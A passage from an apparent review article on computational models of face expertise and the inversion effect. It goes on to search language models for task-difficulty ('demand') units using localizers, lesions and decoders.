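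An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four same-class pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four different-class pairs have similarities of 0.65, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The same-class pair is more similar in 15 of the 16 possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.94. If turning the pictures upside down changes the same-class similarities to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and the different-class similarities to 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, the same-class pair is more similar in only 10 of 16 comparisons, and the AUC falls to 0.63. The inversion effect is the difference between the two AUCs, 0.31.

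The next table gives the effect size for each category in the network trained on that category, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between upright and inverted scores divided by their spread).

| | 260 classes | 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.94 | 7.34 |
| Individual birds | Not tested | 4.79 |
| Bird species | 2.67 | 2.93 |
| Objects | 2.53 | 1.84 |

The drop in AUC did not differ significantly between faces and individual birds (p = 0.24), although d was larger for faces. Both drops were much larger than those for bird species and objects. The face network showed no inversion effect for individual birds, and the bird network showed none for faces.

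The level of categorisation seems to determine how large the effect is, and the training category seems to determine which pictures produce it. The most useful comparison is between bird species and individual birds, because both sets show birds but are labelled at different levels. However, the sets contain different photographs, and species vary more in shape and colour than members of one species do.

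The design is also incomplete as a factorial experiment:

| | Kind | Subtype | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inanimate objects | Trained | No network | No network |
| Birds | No network | Trained | Trained |
| Faces | No network | No network | Trained |

No network learned to sort faces coarsely, so there is no way to tell how much of the large face effect comes from naming individuals. The statistics also need some caution, because Yovel and colleagues treated 30 batches of test pairs much like 30 participants, but the public data for *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects* contain only one set of trained weights for each condition. The small p-values show that the result holds for other pairs of pictures, but not that it would hold for another network trained from a different start, and the individual-bird result depends on one network.

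### Why a face-like effect doesn't prove a shared mechanism

Faces and individual birds both produce a large inversion effect in these networks. The face network and the bird network share no weights, so the effect comes from a separate mechanism in each. Two mechanisms can show the same effect because each has learned the same kind of task.

Yovel and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting, in which a system adapts so closely to its training pictures that it performs badly on different ones. Telling very similar things apart requires close adaptation to their usual orientation, so turning them upside down reduces accuracy. This account doesn't require the network to process faces as wholes. The effect was still large for individual birds, which had no obvious arrangement of parts like a face's eyes, nose and mouth.

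The experiment can't show that one network, or one brain, would keep the two categories apart, because each network learned only one fine-grained task. Yovel and colleagues accept this limit and point to the dual-task network of Dobs and colleagues as evidence that categories can separate inside one system. They also predict that experts in individual birds will have a brain region for birds outside the face-selective regions.

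The face network may also show no inversion effect for birds because it barely distinguishes upright birds, and so has little accuracy to lose when they are upside down. But poor performance with upright birds would mean that practice with faces had not transferred to birds, as it should if both relied on a shared mechanism for fine discrimination.

### Starting from faces or from objects

In *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*, Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) tested whether training on faces transfers to other fine discriminations. If the face area is really a fine-discrimination area, a network that has learned to tell faces apart should be a good starting point for telling cars apart. They found that networks trained to categorise objects in general were a better starting point for expert fine discrimination than networks trained to recognise faces.

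Yovel and colleagues cite this study and an earlier one of their own as showing that a face network needs more of its layers retrained than an object network does to reach similar performance on a new fine-grained task. A face network can therefore learn the task, but it is a worse starting point. If brain regions compete for new tasks and the one that is already most useful wins, the region for general object recognition would have an advantage over the face area.

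The comparison of starting points confounds two influences, because the face network had learned finer distinctions while the object network had learned from a wider range of pictures. The wider range evidently helped more. Learning fine distinctions could still have helped somewhat, and another group of modellers had been reporting for years that it does.

### Faster learning of new fine distinctions

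Garrison Cottrell's group at the University of California, San Diego, started from the assumption that the face area does help with Greebles or cars once a person becomes expert in them, and asked why a region that began with faces would take on such different objects. Joyce and Cottrell (2003), in *Solving the Visual Expertise Mystery*, proposed that it learns them sooner than competing regions do.

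Their pictures showed faces, books, cans, cups and Greebles, with several individuals of each. A fixed procedure reduced every picture to 40 numbers, which went into a network with one layer of 60 hidden units, the units between input and output. The experiment then had two phases:

1. A "basic" network learned to sort pictures into faces, books, cans and cups. An "expert" network learned this too, but also learned to name ten individuals in one of the four categories.
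2. Both kinds of network learned to name ten Greebles while continuing with their original task. Joyce and Cottrell counted the epochs, or passes through the training pictures, until the error on Greebles fell below a set level.

They trained ten networks on each of five first-phase tasks and copied each network at 11 points during training, which gave 550 networks for the second phase. Every type of expert learned the Greebles faster than the basic networks did. Longer training in the first phase helped the experts, most of all the face experts, but did not help the basic networks. All the networks had seen the same pictures in the first phase, so the experts' advantage came from what they had learned to do with those pictures.

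The proposed mechanism is that expert training makes the hidden units' responses vary more within a category. A basic network has to give every face the same label, so its hidden units can respond similarly to different faces. An expert network has to magnify the differences among faces, and the features that do this happen to magnify the differences among Greebles too.

A simplified example shows why this speeds up learning. Suppose that an output unit must respond to one Greeble more than to another by 1.0, and that it receives input from one hidden unit through a weight *w*. The hidden unit's activations are h₁ and h₂, so

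difference in output = w(h₁ − h₂).

| | h₁ | h₂ | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 0.51 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Expert network | 0.60 | 0.40 | 5 |

Training changes weights in small steps, so a weight takes much longer to reach 100 than to reach 5. The steps that separate the two Greebles are also smaller in the basic network, because their size depends on the same difference in activation.

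Joyce and Cottrell found this relation in their own networks. Expert networks whose hidden units varied more across Greebles before Greeble training learned them sooner. With training, the hidden units in expert networks moved away from the range where their output changes most steeply with their input, yet they still learned faster. Joyce and Cottrell had expected the units to stay in that range, which would let the weights change quickly.

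These hidden units resemble unit B in the first section, which responded differently to different faces without preferring faces on average. The model predicts that neurons in the face area will likewise respond differently to different objects of expertise. Brain scans of experts usually measure the average response, which can stay the same while a region's responses become more variable. The model therefore suggests why the face area would take on a new task, but a further assumption is needed to explain why its average response would rise.

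### Controls in the Cottrell models

Expert networks in the first experiments also had more labels to learn, 14 compared with 4. Perhaps any network that had to divide its pictures into more classes would have learned Greebles faster.

Tran, Joyce and Cottrell (2004), in *Visual Expertise Depends on How You Slice the Space*, removed this difference by using six printed letters in six fonts. They trained some networks to name the letter and others to name the font, so both had the same pictures and six possible answers. The letter networks had to group similar shapes, such as an A in two fonts, while the font networks had to tell them apart. The font networks then learned Greebles faster, for every amount of first-phase training tested. Fonts don't look like faces, so resemblance to faces can't explain the advantage.

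But naming fonts was harder than naming letters, and networks failed to learn the task when Tran and colleagues tried 15 fonts. Tong, Joyce and Cottrell (2005), in *Are Greebles Special?*, therefore compared tasks of roughly equal difficulty. Basic networks learned to sort ten kinds of object, expert networks learned to name ten faces, and error fell at about the same rate in both. Each network then learned ten individual lamps, ships or swords in addition to its first task, and the expert networks again learned faster than the basic ones.

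In a separate experiment, Tong and colleagues used each of the original five categories in turn as the new one. Cup-expert networks learned faces faster than basic networks did, so the benefit held in both directions.

| Experiment | Same pictures in the first phase | Same number of labels | Similar difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce and Cottrell | Yes | No | No |
| Tran and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
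| Tong and colleagues, faces against ten kinds of object | No | Yes | Approximately |

No experiment in the table controls for every potential confound, but each confound is absent from at least one experiment, so the advantage is unlikely to come from any single confound.

Cottrell (2018) later summarised this work in *Why is the Fusiform Face Area Recruited for Other Domains of Expertise?*, where he calls the magnification of small differences the "spreading transform". He notes that the expert networks had almost perfected their first task within 100 epochs, yet further training on it continued to speed up the learning of Greebles, which is odd because overtraining usually makes transfer harder. He concludes that the task matters rather than the category, and suggests that people would have a fusiform can area if their parents had been cans.

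### Why the two sets of networks disagree

Both groups asked which earlier training best prepares a network to make new fine distinctions. In Cottrell's models, training on faces or another task requiring fine distinctions worked best, whereas Kanwisher and colleagues found that general object training did.

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2019), in *Visual Expertise and the Familiar Face Advantage*, had already tested the claim on a larger network, with a control that helps to explain the conflict. They trained VGG-16 on either a large set of faces or an equally large set of ImageNet pictures with all birds and vehicles removed. The face network was substantially worse than the object network at matching both bird species and car models. Prior exposure to birds or cars can't explain this difference, and training on a much larger set of faces made little difference to the result.

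Another comparison used two networks trained on the same ImageNet pictures, one with the standard labels and the other with coarser, everyday labels, so only the level of categorisation differed. Finer labels helped moderately with birds. With cars the effect was very small, and it reversed after the networks were fine-tuned on cars.

So in a large network the level of categorisation had some influence, but less than the choice of pictures. Blauch and colleagues set their result against a fuller account that Tong's group published in 2008, and suggest that many more pictures and a deeper network allowed the content of the pictures to outweigh the effect of the task. The experiments differ in other ways that probably matter:

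| | Tong and colleagues | Blauch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, with 40 numbers as input | Deep convolutional network with photographs as input |
| Competitor to the face network | Trained on ten kinds of object | Trained on about 600 categories |
| Pictures of one object or class | One image, shifted by a pixel or rotated by up to 3 degrees | Different photographs |
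| Measure | Time to learn the new category | Accuracy in matching new photographs |

The object networks in the two studies are hardly comparable. Sorting 600 categories requires many more fine distinctions than sorting ten kinds of object such as cars, hats and fish, so the object network in the later study also had some training in fine discrimination.

A network can also learn faster than another but end up less accurate. For example, it might reach the required error after 700 epochs instead of 1,000 but classify new photographs less accurately. Blauch and colleagues measured how well their networks performed, not how quickly they learned, so their result doesn't contradict a claim about speed alone. But it weakens Cottrell's argument from speed, because a region that learns a task quickly but performs it worse might not keep that task.

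A theoretical argument suggests that the pictures themselves explain much of the conflict. *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2015) starts from the premise that the visual system has to recognise objects despite changes in their appearance. What the system learns from one set of objects then helps with another only if both sets change in similar ways, and a turning face changes differently from a turning car. The paper concludes that the best recognition system would have separate parts for classes of object that change differently.

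In Cottrell's picture sets, the lamps, swords and Greebles all changed in the same way, by tiny shifts and rotations. Leibo and colleagues would expect learning to transfer under these conditions. Faces, birds and cars in real photographs differ much more in how they change, which would favour separate mechanisms. Both results can hold, but the photographs are closer to what a brain has to process. Repeating Tong and colleagues' experiment with objects photographed from many angles would be a direct check.

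### Equal levels, different processing

Weng and Dahl (2025), in *A computational study of subordinate-level processing in faces and objects*, varied the category and kept the level of categorisation the same. They trained networks to classify human faces, monkey faces, cartoon faces and several kinds of object, all at the subordinate level, which is more specific than the everyday name. They then altered the pictures to test whether the networks relied on separate parts or on the arrangement of parts.

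The object networks relied very little on the arrangement of parts, while reliance on it varied moderately among the three types of face. Weng and Dahl conclude that fine discrimination of objects differs from that of faces, contrary to the expertise hypothesis. Their conference abstract gives no figures for accuracy or effect size, so readers can't judge whether the tasks were equally difficult. An expertise theorist could also reply, as Gauthier does about letters, that objects without a common arrangement of parts shouldn't be expected to produce face-like expertise.

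Together with Yovel and colleagues' findings on individual birds, the result suggests that one face-like effect can occur without another. Birds produced a large inversion effect without a clear effect of the arrangement of their parts, so an inversion effect is poor evidence that a network, or perhaps a person, is using arrangement.

### Two equally fine tasks in one network

The dual-task network of Dobs and colleagues left open whether its filters had divided by category or by level of categorisation, since it named individual people but only kinds of object. Settling this requires one network with two tasks that are equally fine but concern different categories, such as 200 individual faces and 200 individual birds. A second network should learn two tasks at different levels within one category. Each explanation then predicts a different set of results on the segregation index from the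 previous section:

| Tasks in one network | If filters divide by category | If filters divide by level |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people and kinds of object | High | High |
| Individual people and individual birds | High | Near 0 |
| Individual birds and bird species | Near 0 | High |

The first row is the original experiment, where a high index fits both explanations. In the second row, telling people apart and telling birds apart would both depend on any shared filters for fine discrimination, so lesions aimed at either task would impair both. Intermediate values in both of the last two rows would mean that category and level each contribute.

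In 2005, Tong and colleagues used a design close to the one in the second row. By the end of their experiment, a single network was naming ten individual faces and ten individual lamps, ships or swords. They measured how quickly it learned and how its hidden units responded, but did not lesion it. Lesions might have been misleading anyway, because the network had only 60 hidden units and Bullinaria found accidental double dissociations in small networks. Yovel and colleagues used both tasks in the second row, but in separate networks.

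A second check would be to count shared filters. The researcher would find the 20% of filters that matter most for naming people and the 20% that matter most for naming birds. If the two sets were unrelated, about 20% of the filters in the bird set would also be in the people set by chance. Filters that served fine discrimination in general would matter for both tasks, so the overlap would be well above 20%.

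Equal numbers of classes and pictures wouldn't guarantee that the tasks are equally fine-grained. Two hundred birds of one species might look more alike than 200 people, or less alike. The researcher could choose the individuals so that separate single-task networks reach the same accuracy, then use random lesions to check that both tasks decline at the same rate. Training several networks from different starting weights would show whether the division is reliable, which the single networks of Yovel and colleagues can't show.

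A high index in the second row would not rule out the image-feature explanation, because faces and birds might need different filters simply because they look different. A network could instead be trained to name both the letter and the font in the same images, using letters and fonts like those of Tran and colleagues. Any division among its filters would then have to come from the tasks. For categories, the equivalent would be two families of artificial objects built from the same curves, edges and textures in different arrangements, with the same number of individuals in each.

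## Searching models for units that respond to demand itself

In the tests so far, demand was an alternative explanation to rule out. An artificial network might develop units that respond to demand whatever the task, as the multiple-demand network in the human brain does. If it did, researchers could check directly whether a supposed face unit was really a demand unit.

Language models and vision-language models suit this search better than feedforward vision networks. They receive the task as part of their input, so a researcher can make it harder by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing the question doesn't change a feedforward vision network's activations. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers called blocks. For every token, each block outputs a list of several thousand numbers, and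 the studies below treat each place in a block's list as one unit. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per list therefore has 131,072 units.

### Hard sums and easy sums

A demand localizer for people usually compares an easier and a harder version of the same task. EvLab's *Localizer tasks* describes one in which people watch squares appear on a grid and remember where they were. The squares appear one at a time in the easier version and two at a time in the harder one.

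AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted an arithmetic version for language models. They used 100 hard addition or subtraction problems with numbers between 100 and 200, and 100 easy ones with numbers between 1 and 20. They averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens in a problem, compared hard with easy problems using a t-test, and selected the 1% of units with the highest t-values.

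The same method had worked well for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues had compared units' responses to sentences with their responses to lists of made-up words in 18 models, and lesioned the selected units in ten of them. In Phi-3.5-Mini, for example, removing the top 1% of units lowered the average score on three language tests from 77.7% to 41.0%, while removing the same number of random units lowered it only to 76.0%.

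The search for demand units covered ten models, each tested on 4,914 mathematics questions with four possible answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over five difficulty levels. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | No lesion | Demand units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
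| LLaMA-2-13B | 29.4% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 34.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 25.8% | 25.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.0% | 28.5% | 26.9% |

The demand lesion did clearly more damage than the random one only in the first three models. The effect was large in Phi. In LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma the gap was about 3 points, and with only three random lesions per model, a gap that size could depend on which random units the researchers drew.

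Among the other models, Falcon and LLaMA-2-7B were close to chance before the lesion, so it could hardly lower their scores. Qwen2.5-3B lost about 9 points whichever units the researchers removed, which suggests that it is fragile in general. In the remaining four, neither lesion had much effect. These models may have no demand units, or they may have units that the arithmetic problems didn't identify. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that 1% is an arbitrary size, and that they tested no model above 13 billion weights.

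They expected removing true demand units to do more damage on harder questions, and they report this pattern in the same three models. The accuracies at each level support it less strongly. Phi lost 14.0 points on the easiest questions and only 4.6 on the hardest, where it had less room to fall because it scored 31.9% before the lesion. As a share of its accuracy above chance, it lost 51% at the easiest level and 66% at the hardest, so whether the damage grows with difficulty depends on how it is measured. LLaMA-2-13B lost nothing at the easiest level, but it was already guessing there before the lesion. Its losses from the second level to the fifth were 7.4, 5.3, 3.9 and 5.5 points, so they did not grow with difficulty. Gemma's losses show no steady trend either.

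### Sixteen models and two localizers

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion weights. They reused two localizers from the earlier study, one for arithmetic and one for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what other people believe). The theory-of-mind localizer compares ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph or similar record is out of date. Both sets require keeping track of outdated information, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

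For each localizer, they lesioned three sets of units, each containing 1% of the model:

| Set | How they chose it |
|---|---|
| Top | Highest t-values |
| Bottom | Lowest t-values |
| Random | Drawn from all blocks, 15 times per model |

They then gave the models three theory-of-mind tests made of stories or conversations, and three tests of mathematics and general reasoning, two of which included pictures. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work through a problem in writing.

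Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both control lesions on any of the six tests. On the mathematics questions that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top or the random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the arithmetic localizer's top units did more damage on average than removing the theory-of-mind localizer's top units. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that their localizers did not separate the two abilities.

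The t-value measures a difference in activation between conditions, not a level of activity. The damage seems surprising because they describe the bottom units as the least active. The next table shows made-up averages for three units whose activations vary equally.

| | Hard sums | Easy sums | Difference | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Top |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Neither |
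| Unit 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 | Bottom |

Unit 2 is the inactive unit, but unit 3 ends up in the "low-activation" set because it responds more to easy sums than to hard ones. Unit 3 distinguishes the two kinds of sum as well as unit 1 does, so it is unsurprising that units like it matter for mathematics.

The sign of the difference also means less here than in a brain scan. A transformer block's outputs can be negative, so a unit that goes from −3 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones has a negative t-value even though its output has moved further from zero. In many of these models, reversing the sign of one of these outputs throughout the network, along with the signs of the weights that produce and use it, would leave every answer unchanged. A search for demand units should therefore include large differences in either direction and use units with t-values near zero as controls.

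### A shared resource, a poor localizer or general damage

There are at least three ways to explain why the arithmetic units mattered for theory of mind.

The most interesting explanation is that the units belong to a resource that any demanding task uses, like the brain's multiple-demand network. If so, removing them should also harm mathematics more than removing random units does. Jamaa and colleagues found no such difference, so their results don't support this explanation. However, an average over many models could hide an effect in a few.

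Two tasks can also share units that don't respond to demand. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) lesioned theory-of-mind units in 20 language models. For two of their localizers, the lesion harmed the models' ability to track objects in a text about as much as it harmed theory of mind. Stories about false beliefs often depend on where an object has moved, so the two tasks could share units for tracking objects, regardless of how hard the tasks are.

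Another possibility is that the localizers chose the wrong units. Ten stories of each kind are very few for testing more than 100,000 units. In a model with 131,072 units, taking the top 1% always yields about 1,310, even if none has a real preference. With ten stories per condition, chance alone would give these units t-values above about 2.55. The theory-of-mind set may therefore have been little better than a random set. Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote 100 stories per condition with the help of another language model, and they did find that lesioning theory-of-mind units did slightly more damage than control lesions.

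The arithmetic localizer used enough sums, but it is not clear what it measured. The hard sums contained larger numbers, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would pass. Averaging over all the tokens makes this worse, because a language model reads from left to right and can't start adding "137 + 158" while it is processing the first number. Much of the average therefore reflects reading the numbers rather than adding them. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead used the activation at the last token before the answer, when the model has seen the whole sum.

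Finally, the lesions may have caused general damage, which would affect whichever task was more fragile. The results for Qwen2.5-3B fit this explanation. In the experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues, random lesions lowered its accuracy on false-belief questions from 81.8% to 46.9%, while lesioning its theory-of-mind units lowered it only to 77.1%. Setting units to zero may be one cause of such damage. Zeroing a unit whose output is normally close to 20 changes the input to later blocks far more than zeroing one whose output is normally close to 0.1, whatever information the units carry. Replacing each unit's output with its average would reduce this problem.

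A poor localizer and general damage could together explain everything Jamaa and colleagues found, without any demand units. They compared the two localizers only on theory-of-mind tests, so the comparison can't test this explanation further. If the arithmetic lesion was simply more severe, it should also lower mathematics scores more than the other lesion does. To check this, a study would have to run both kinds of test under both lesions, with easy and hard questions in each.

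### Arithmetic against stories

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a seemingly clearer result. The model is an existing network for images, sound and text, given extra training to encourage neighbouring units to respond alike. Its demand localizer identified 586 units that responded more to arithmetic problems than to stories, with a d′ of 0.54, which means that such a unit responds more strongly to a random arithmetic problem than to a random story about 65% of the time. This preference was stronger than that of the model's theory-of-mind units (0.15) and weaker than that of its language units (1.39).

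The control condition was the average of the false-belief and false-photograph stories. The paper describes these stories as requiring little computation, but they also contain people, objects and events, while the arithmetic problems contain numbers. A unit that responds more to numbers can therefore look like one that responds to demand, which is the confound from the opening example in reverse.

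Three made-up units show how much the choice of contrast matters:

| | Easy sums | Hard sums | Easy stories | Hard stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number unit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Large-number unit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Demand unit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

| | Hard sums − easy stories | Hard sums − easy sums | Hard stories − easy stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number unit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large-number unit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
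| Demand unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing hard sums with easy stories gives 1 for all three units. The contrast that AlKhamissi and colleagues used excludes the number unit but still selects the large-number unit. Only the demand unit also responds more to hard stories than to easy ones. If the stories in the 2026 study were as demanding as the arithmetic, its contrast would miss even the demand unit, because hard sums minus hard stories gives 0 for that unit.

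The contrast comes from a localizer that works well in people, where neuroscientists apply it only within frontal and parietal areas that other tasks have already linked to demand. This excludes regions elsewhere in the brain that merely respond to numbers. Nobody has mapped comparable areas in a language model.

The same paper tested the role of its visual units by suppressing the most face-selective 10%, which reduced face identification to almost nothing and left the other categories largely intact. It reports no such test for the demand units, so there is no evidence yet that those units are necessary for arithmetic, let alone for other demanding tasks. The spatial training changed where the selective units lay but didn't create their selectivity, since a version without that training had selective units of similar number and strength.

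### Requiring the same effect in several tasks

The table suggests a better localizer. The researcher writes hard and easy versions of several unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, remembering a list and answering questions about a story, and computes a separate t-value for each. A unit's score is the smallest of them:

score = min(t_arithmetic, t_memory, t_story).

A unit with t-values of 9, 8 and 0.5 scores 0.5 and fails, however strongly it responds to hard sums. To find units whose output falls as demand rises, the researcher runs the same test with all the signs reversed.

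Requiring several effects at once also reduces false positives. With a one-sided threshold of p < 0.05, about 6,550 of 131,072 units would pass a single contrast by chance. If the three contrasts were independent, only about 16 would pass all of them. They might not be independent, because hard prompts tend to be longer and contain rarer words in every task. The researcher should match the prompts for length and vocabulary, or make some of the hard prompts shorter than the easy ones.

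Keeping the material the same and changing only the instruction is safer still. For example, a prompt can ask for either the first word in a list or the word that comes last alphabetically, then give the same eight words in both cases. With a vision-language model, the prompt could ask either an easy or a hard question, followed by the same photograph.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried such a rule for theory of mind. A unit had to respond more to every type of target story than to every type of control story, and its score was the smallest t-value across these pairs of story types. They took their control units from those with t-values closest to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom set. In the two groups of stories where they could compare the methods, the strict rule and an ordinary contrast shared 50% of their units in one group and 66% in the other.

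However, the strict rule brought no clear benefit. Lesioning the units it selected did not have credibly different effects from lesioning those the ordinary contrast selected, and its units were less likely to keep their preference on new stories. Because the rule takes the smallest of several noisy numbers, it needs more items per task. It may still be more useful for finding units that respond to demand than for finding theory-of-mind units, because arithmetic, memory and story questions have less content in common than several kinds of story about minds.

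Units that passed would then need a lesion test on tasks not used to select them. If these units handle demand in general, removing them should lower accuracy more on the hard version of a new task than on the easy version, and this difference should be larger than the one produced by removing other units whose outputs are normally as large. Accuracy should be well below 100% on the easy version and well above chance on the hard version, or the scale problem in Phi's results will return. The researcher should also check that the hard versions are hard for the model. A large language model may add 137 and 158 as reliably as 7 and 12, in which case the localizer only compares large numbers with small ones.

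### Difficulty that a decoder can read

A model could carry information about difficulty without having any demand units. Researchers can test for such information by training a decoder to predict from the model's activations whether a problem is hard. In related work, Hu and colleagues used measures from inside language models to predict how accurately and quickly people respond.

Two made-up units show how decoding can succeed where the stricter localizer finds nothing:

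| | Easy sums | Hard sums | Easy stories | Hard stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit V | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit W | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| V + W | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A decoder that adds the activations of units V and W, and labels an item "hard" when the total exceeds 3.5, is always correct. But unit V responds only to the difficulty of sums, and unit W only to the difficulty of stories. Neither unit would pass a test for sensitivity to difficulty in both tasks, and removing unit V would impair performance only on sums.

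Testing the decoder on a new task shows the difference. A decoder trained only on sums would classify a problem as hard when unit V's activation exceeded 2.5, so it would classify every story as easy. A decoder trained on sums and stories that also worked for memory problems would be better evidence for a signal that different tasks share.

Even then, the signal might reflect the prompt rather than the model's own processing. Long problems with unusual words are often hard, so a program given only the prompt's length and vocabulary could predict difficulty fairly well. The decoder has to outperform such a program before its success is much evidence about demand. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

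A decoder that works across tasks could also reveal something that a search for single units would miss. Demand might produce a small change in thousands of units, none of which passes the test alone. The topographic study used a method that could test such a pattern. To make its model see faces, the researchers calculated how the average activations for faces differed from those for everything else, then added this difference to the activations of some face units. With 15% of the face units changed in this way, the model reported a face for nearly every stimulus. For demand, the corresponding pattern would be

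v = average activations for hard problems − average activations for easy problems,

calculated over several tasks. If subtracting v impaired the hard version of a new task and left the easy version alone, the model would have a demand signal that it uses, even without a single demand unit.
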